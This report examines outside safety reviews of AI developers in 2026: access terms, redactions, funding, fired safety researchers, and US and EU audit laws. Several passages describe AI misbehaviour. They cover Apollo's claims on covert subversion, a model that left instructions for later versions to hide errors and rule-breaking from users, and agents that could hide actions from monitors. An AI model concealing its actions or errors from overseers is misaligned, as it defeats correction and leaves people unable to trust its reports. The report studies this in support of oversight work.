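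Excluding model architecture could matter because evaluators may have to take the company's word on whether a model could do much of its thinking without writing it down, a question on METR's 2025 assurance checklist. Anthropic worries that people who also work with its competitors could leak the design. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they are important enough.

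METR has also separated the team from the rest of its staff. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team's six members from showing a puzzling result to most of the colleagues who might understand it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce would examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability,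 the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

The commentator thezvi quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | People and duration | What they may see | What they assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained versions; relevant training data and test results; records of changes to training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; approved staff | Four claims about subversion |
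| METR | First phase covers one training run | Partly trained versions of the model, samples of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety-case documents, and staff who can explain them | Whether the alignment tests are good enough and cover enough |
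| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Models' internal activity, including during training | No stated safety claim; the team helps OpenAI monitor and correct training |

Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it doesn't necessarily give the public a way to check OpenAI's claims.

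METR can set its own priorities within the training run and may later do a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring if the two sides can agree on its scope. OpenAI acknowledged that the first phase was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents. Transluce's planned second assessment would include how test results influence the decision to release a model, which none of the other descriptions mentions.

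### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to evaluate because it specifies the claims. "Subversion" here means that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will assess in two stages whether:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
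4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Each claim addresses a way the others could fail. A model that recognises tests might satisfy claim 2 by behaving well in them and still misbehave on real tasks. Claim 3 is about those tasks, but its evidence comes largely from monitoring, so it is only as reliable as claim 4.

If monitors notice each attempt at subversion with probability d, independently of the others, they will miss all three of a model's attempts with probability (1 − d)³. When d is 90%, this is 0.1%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such attempts. When d is 20%, it is about 51%, so a clean record would be weak evidence. METR and Redwood had found that summer that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Apollo will therefore need to know whether the records it receives come from before or after OpenAI fixed this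 flaw.

Apollo's verdict would also depend on what counts as subversion and which models and periods are covered. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. A model that did this at work would seem to have attempted subversion. But Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods, so it could correctly confirm claim 3 within those limits even if the claim were false for OpenAI's models in general. Readers therefore need the list of models and dates along with the verdict.

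OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not be able to tell why something was withheld, since it can't examine what it hasn't received, but it has promised to list the questions it was unable to assess.

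### Whether this is employee-like access

Several researchers said that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow. Ordinary employees can talk to each other and read the company's Slack messages without asking permission, but she said that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the Slack messages.

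Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides which to approve. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who thinks the company has misled Apollo can't say so in confidence. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic did allow private conversations with staff.

The most informed critics were three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking his colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three over inappropriate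 sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance against the company, but they also saw the negotiations from inside. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. In the announcement, it describes its rules as a balance between deep access and needs such as security and confidentiality. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry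 secrets to competitors, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly meet those commitments, but objects that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

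The critics are right about the promise, because employees have Slack and aren't limited to short engagements with agreed topics and approved interviewees. Legitimate confidentiality concerns don't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic shares them and still gave METR's team roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic withheld specific categories of information, whereas OpenAI grants access one assessment at a time.

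Under OpenAI's arrangement, a team with four months and four precise claims to assess may reach firmer conclusions than one trying to follow a whole company, especially if Krell is right about the volume of documents. Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted by thezvi, called the agreements reasonable collaborations and a good first step if OpenAI expands them. But a narrow assessment is poorly suited to finding problems nobody thought to include. None of the four claims covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and to check that, an evaluator would need something close to the access Altman described.

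### First findings

By 23 November 2026, METR had published nothing that it described as the work of its new team at Anthropic. After the team's arrival was announced, METR released reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report: the misalignment chapter on 20 October and the automated research chapter on 5 November. It presented both as external reviews, like those it had written before it had a team there. The findings about OpenAI's monitoring were also published that October, but they came from the summer visit.

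Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. It gave no starting date, but if its four months began with the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027. Transluce's six weeks could have ended by late December if it started at once. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

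## Who pays the reviewer and who decides what is published

Transluce accepted its limit on publication before starting work. A reviewer also has to settle in advance whether the developer can stop or edit the review, who will pay for it, and what employees can safely tell the reviewer. No matter how much the reviewer saw, these terms affect how much readers can learn from the published result.

### From a veto to narrow redactions

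In early 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, because the process was still a pilot. Under their nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked the text before publication, which METR says was mainly to remove sensitive information. METR submitted both versions on 4 March and published its review on 12 March.

Anthropic did not use the veto. During the check, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR still argues in the published text that these changes were too significant for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6, but readers can't tell how big the changes were.

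Even an unused veto can influence a review, because a reviewer may soften the worst finding to get the rest published. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if the review had never appeared. A veto over a secret review would be much worse, because nobody outside would know the review existed.

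METR got better terms for its pilot study of four companies' internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Longer-term access was harder to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with past negotiations said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. A developer allowed to remove all its intellectual property from a review could therefore leave out some of the most important evidence.

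Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced that it could no longer veto METR's findings. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The table compares these terms with earlier ones, those for Anthropic's two lower tiers, and those Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November, as quoted by thezvi.

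| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | What can the reviewer say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the text | Confidential material, which included a comparison with an earlier draft | METR described the removal and said its conclusions had not changed |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, early 2026 | Yes, Anthropic had a general veto | Sensitive information | METR could say whether there were any redactions |
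| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Anything, in effect | Not stated |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Redacted passages | The evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No | Narrow categories of information | METR can challenge redactions publicly without revealing the content |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo's summary mentions no veto | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

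SecureBio, in the first tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing, although it makes sense to start a new partner on a small task. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by saying in advance what SecureBio has to do to move up, such as keeping secrets and meeting deadlines.

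A developer that cannot veto a review may still be able to delay it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and private staff interviews, and that the public be able to see the limits on access and what the developer redacted. A two-month delay does little harm to a review of general practices, but could make a review of a new model useless to anyone deciding whether to use it. A reviewer should therefore ask for a fixed period, such as ten working days, after which it can publish even if the developer has not replied.

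Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and a later one in which attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either incident. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target, so developers can reasonably negotiate over its security.

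Some reviewers keep the most sensitive details from their colleagues. According to METR (2026), after a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic received the 26-page report, while only some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. Restricting access to the report protected Anthropic while it dealt with the vulnerabilities, but left fewer people able to check the tester's work.

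### Publishing what employees say

Apollo can publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could publish this if the monitoring records showed a two-week gap. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that it had sought an attestation relevant to its claim about internal use and had not received one. Readers would know that something was unresolved, but perhaps not that it concerned a monitor.

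There are good reasons to require OpenAI to confirm what its employees say. Employees can be mistaken, and a casual remark about a colleague's project is poor evidence for a public finding. But OpenAI often controls both the records that could prove the statement and the attestation that could replace them. A refusal to confirm is also hard to interpret, because the claim might be false, true but embarrassing, or too expensive to check.

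A better rule would require OpenAI to confirm the statement, deny it or say that it doesn't know, and to give a reason. Apollo could then publish a denial alongside its own view of the evidence. The engineer would also need protection, since asking OpenAI to confirm the statement may reveal who talked to Apollo.

### METR's test of redactions

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from its own risk report. METR assessed these redactions in four ways, and used the same test for the Opus 4.6 report in 2026:

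- **Scope:** what kind of information the developer removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the developer's public reasons
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report

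Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. METR had the full text and reached these conclusions:

| Part of the test | Result for the five redactions |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic removed five passages and marked each one with a footnote |
| Justification | Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR would have added operational security |
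| Balance | Publishing any of the five would have cost Anthropic something without greatly improving public understanding of the risk. Anthropic could have published some information from one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The redactions therefore passed, with small reservations about labels and one passage. A developer that accepted the reservation about the passage could publish the harmless part and keep the rest secret.

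A redaction can be justified even if it is material. Anthropic kept details about differences between models out of its 2025 report. Those details mattered to METR's assessment, but METR still thought Anthropic was right to keep them secret because competitors could have used them.

METR's materiality question, as worded, is too narrow because it covers only disagreements. Suppose Northgate redacts the one piece of evidence that convinced a reviewer that Heron's score was accurate. The reviewer agrees with Northgate, so the redaction isn't material to any disagreement, but readers can't see why the reviewer agrees. In practice, METR avoided this problem by also considering whether redacted information had influenced its conclusions. Anyone reusing the test should ask about that influence from the start.

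The test also works only if the reviewer can compare the published report with the original. In 2025 METR had both versions and could confirm to readers that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. But a developer can avoid the test by leaving a sensitive fact out of the original and giving it to the reviewer in a private message. Reviewers should therefore apply the same four questions to any private answer that changes their verdict.

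### Paying for the work

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free model access for its evaluations and research. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Many of these employees own shares in their company, so METR's findings could affect their personal wealth.

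METR's money comes mainly from foundations, individual donors and pooled charitable funds. UK AISI also supports it, and a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks brings in a small part of its income. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that sum would pay for well over a hundred audits at the lowest assurance level, but the money also has to fund METR's research.

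Good reviewers are expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs people who understand current research, and it has to compete with the developers on pay to hire them.

Donations also put pressure on a reviewer, because many people who give to an organisation like METR are worried about AI and might be less keen to fund a long series of reassuring reviews. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall view of the risk in three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, so there is little sign that its donors have pushed it towards alarming conclusions.

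METR refuses payment but still depends on developers for access. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts consider a threat to independence. A developer that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer back. Losing access could do more damage than losing a fee to an organisation whose influence depends on seeing unreleased models.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. This would make it easier to support many competent evaluators without relying on a few donors. The usual safeguard is a fee fixed in advance and paid whatever the result. That removes the reward for a favourable report, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract.

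Accenture has a more serious conflict, because its joint business with Anthropic gives it an interest in Anthropic's success well beyond any evaluation fee. For example, a consultancy might charge $2 million for an assessment and earn $50 million a year from a joint business with the same developer. If a harsh report would increase the chance of losing that business by five percentage points, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year, more than the fee.

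The evaluators who signed the open letter were therefore right to object to reviewers having other significant business with the developer, as well as to badly designed fees. A large consultancy can supply more people than METR, and its staff may be honest. Separating its evaluation and sales teams would help, but its senior managers would still benefit from both. A favourable report from such a firm deserves less weight than a critical one, because only the critical one goes against the firm's financial interest.

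### Other ways to fund and choose reviewers

The arrangements so far differ in who pays, but in all of them the developer chooses the reviewer. Changing the source of the money would solve only part of the problem:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The reviewer wants repeat business |
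| Donations | Donors | The developer, by granting access | The developer can withdraw access |
| Pooled fund | Several developers or donors, through an independent board | The board or the developer | Contributors can stop paying |
| Compulsory levy | All developers above a certain size | Depends on the law | The developer may still choose the reviewer |
| Government assignment | The government or a levy | A public body | Political pressure, or officials who choose badly |

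With a pooled fund, no single developer could punish a reviewer by cancelling its fee. But if all the contributors disliked strict reviews, they could let the fund shrink. A levy would prevent this because developers would have to pay whether or not they liked the results. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, is already funded in a similar way, with most of its costs covered by fees that those banks have to pay.

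If a government body, rather than the developer, chose the reviewer, the reviewer could not win future work by pleasing the developer and would have less reason to go easy on it. The government body would need to know enough about AI to choose competent people, and the developer would need some way to object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest or poor security.

Such changes have worked in a pollution-control experiment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors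 reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Rechecking is also easier for pollution, since a second team can measure the same chimney, while in AI two competent teams can disagree about what to measure. Still, the result is a good reason to change how developers choose reviewers as well as how they pay them.

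### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak, who had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he pointed out that talking to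 METR had been his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Her case is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI treats contact with evaluators, although she thought OpenAI's reasons for firing her did not add up.

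OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. It first said that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It later added that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

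OpenAI's wording suggests that it objected at least partly to information shared with the evaluators, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted to punish cooperation. An employee with permission to work with an evaluator can still share something the permission doesn't cover. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people who had criticised it. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

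In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak said he feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, though it was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

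A reviewer can reduce the danger to employees by settling the rules before anyone talks. The agreement should name the developer's contacts, list in writing what they may share, and say whom they can ask about doubtful cases. It should also protect employees who, in good faith, tell the reviewer something they weren't allowed to share. Such a mistake usually does much less harm than a public leak, because a reviewer bound by a nondisclosure agreement still has to keep the information confidential. The developer should also have to tell the reviewer if it removes a contact during the review, because that person may have been a source of information as well as an administrator.

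### What reviewers should disclose

Reviewers often leave out facts that readers need to judge their independence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, including the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. The paper proposed that auditors publish a card covering their identity, the evaluation's scope and methods, the resources they could use, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review.

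When a reviewer doesn't mention conflicts of interest, readers can't tell whether there were none or the reviewer left them out, so an explicit "none" is useful. METR's policy is to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it has been unable to remove. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, it also lists the kinds of private evidence it received and explains Anthropic's right to check the text. These disclosures make the reviews a much better model than the typical report that Staufer and colleagues describe.

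A reviewer of Northgate's system card could publish the following:

> Northgate chose us for this review. It paid us no fee but gave us free use of its models, worth about $40,000. One of our nine employees owns Northgate shares and took no part in the work. We have no other business with Northgate. We had three weeks with the released version of Heron and read the transcripts of all forty cyber tests. We asked for the records of earlier tests but did not receive them. Northgate had ten working days to request redactions and could not stop publication. It removed two passages. One describes a security flaw and does not affect our conclusions. The other contains part of our evidence that the scoring was wrong, so readers cannot fully check that finding. An employee gave us information relevant to our conclusion about elicitation. We could not confirm it independently, and Northgate declined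 to confirm or deny it.

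## Laws and agreements that call for outside review

Nearly all the reviews described so far took place because a developer agreed to them. By December 2026 Illinois had passed a law that will require large developers to hire outside auditors, and the European Commission had the power to test models itself. A bill in Congress would require more than the Illinois law does. Reviewers would answer different questions under these measures, so a developer could pass one kind of review and fail another.

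### Compliance and adequacy

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would require two kinds of review. Section 4 would make a large developer hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the frontier AI framework of such developer". The framework is the developer's published safety policy. Section 5 would make the largest developers also pay for "ongoing assessment of the adequacy" of that framework and of their risk monitoring and safeguards.

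Suppose Northgate's policy promises to run forty cyber tests before each release and to add safeguards if a model solves half of them. Northgate ran the tests on Heron, recorded a score of 28% and released the model. A compliance auditor could correctly report that Northgate had followed its policy. A careful auditor might also find the scoring error in the transcripts. But someone assessing adequacy, unlike a compliance auditor, would have to ask whether the tasks resembled a real attack and whether 50% was the right threshold.

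Even a finding of adequacy doesn't mean that the developer's capability claims are true. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could underestimate its model's capabilities and still pass because its safeguards were strong. The most direct way to check a capability claim is to have an outsider test the model.

### The EU's code and the Commission's own powers

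The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model posing systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The Act itself requires developers to evaluate these models but not to use outside evaluators.

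The Code lets a developer skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but it relies on the developer's own judgement that the new model is no more dangerous, which an outside test would check.

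Under the Code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. Developers send any evaluators' reports to the Commission or explain why there are none, and the public gets at most a summary.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, whereas under the Code the developer chooses the evaluator. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall the model.

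### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

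The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It is unclear whether the rule on financial interests would exclude a firm like Accenture, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest" and running a joint business with a developer is not the same as owning its shares.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. The Act doesn't mention interviews or access to models, so a developer might argue that it owes the auditor only documents. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would also cover "personnel" and "systems". The Illinois law protects safety staff who report dangers to officials or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to auditors. An employee who speaks to an auditor may therefore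 be as exposed as the OpenAI researchers said they were.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the report, the auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer decides what to redact and must give reasons. State officials also receive the redacted version.

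The Act sets no penalty for a bad report, but the report may show that the developer broke its own framework, which is a violation that carries a penalty. Only the attorney general can sue, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The attorney general can't use the Act to stop a release.

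Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The auditor may be able to go somewhat further, because the audit covers compliance with all of section 10, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore ask whether "Heron can't give serious help with an attack" was misleading. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer could be wrong about its model and still comply. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is narrower on this point because it covers only the framework.

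### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require disclosure rather than outside review. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that states how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Illinois has a similar rule, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

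MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for audits in both states, but neither law kept the requirement.

Two other California bills from the 2025–26 session concerned the reviewers. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state would approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would require frontier developers to undergo a review. Bills from that session had to pass by 31 August 2026 or lapse, so the final status of each is worth checking before relying on it. Virginia has taken a smaller step with a new law that requires officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

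### The FRONTIER Act

Such organisations are central to the federal bill, which would have the Commerce Department license them. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire.

The adequacy assessment would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The reviewer could see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could challenge redactions they thought were too broad.

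If the reviewer recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The reviewer would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when corrective action is mandatory. A reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day.

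The bill would also give reviewers a good reason not to approve a weak safety case. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, the bill would protect licensed reviewers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, leaving the government as the main check on careless work.

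As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on AI developers, which would probably displace the Illinois audit before it began. That may change, because Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would preserve more protective state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her new version would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

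LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

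| Measure | Who is reviewed, and by whom | What the reviewer sees | What is published | What can follow a bad finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' riskiest models, by evaluators the developer appoints | "Appropriate" access and information | A summary, where needed | The developer must weigh it when deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
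| EU AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models, by the Commission or its experts | The model, including source code | Not specified | Required changes, restriction, recall or fines | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, by an auditor they hire | Necessary materials, unredacted | Summary and redacted report | A lawsuit if the developer broke its framework or the law | Audits start in 2028 |
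| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No required review | Not applicable | The extent of any outside evaluation | Not applicable | California in force; New York from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large developers, by an auditor they hire | Materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework | Bill; would start a year after enactment |
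| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | The largest developers, by a licensed organisation they hire | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Recommended changes; suspension in an emergency | Bill; would start a year after the first suitable licence |

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment or the government's disapproval.

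Developers' own policies vary in how firmly they promise outside review. Since version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required outside review of risk reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic then appoints experts without major conflicts of interest, who receive the report with few or no redactions and publicly review its reasoning and decisions. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it said its models did not yet require such a review.

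OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 commits the company to outside testing of a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible. An auditor could almost never show that OpenAI had broken this commitment.

State laws can make a developer's promise of outside review enforceable. California already penalises large developers that don't comply with their own published frameworks, and Illinois will too. If a developer's framework promises an outside review of every risk report, a compliance auditor can check that the reviews took place, and the attorney general can sue if they didn't. But a developer can avoid the risk of a lawsuit by promising less. Illinois lets it change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

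### Arguments for and against compulsory review

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Publishing more information can't close the gap when many of the important details are legitimately confidential.

The argument for making outside review compulsory is that developers can otherwise refuse it, and a careful company may lose time to a competitor that skips it. A legal duty would remove both problems, provided it applied to all the main developers.

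A legal duty to have reviews would not make them honest. The factories in Gujarat whose auditors misreported pollution were also legally required to have audits. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose its reviewer, although the federal licence would exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest.

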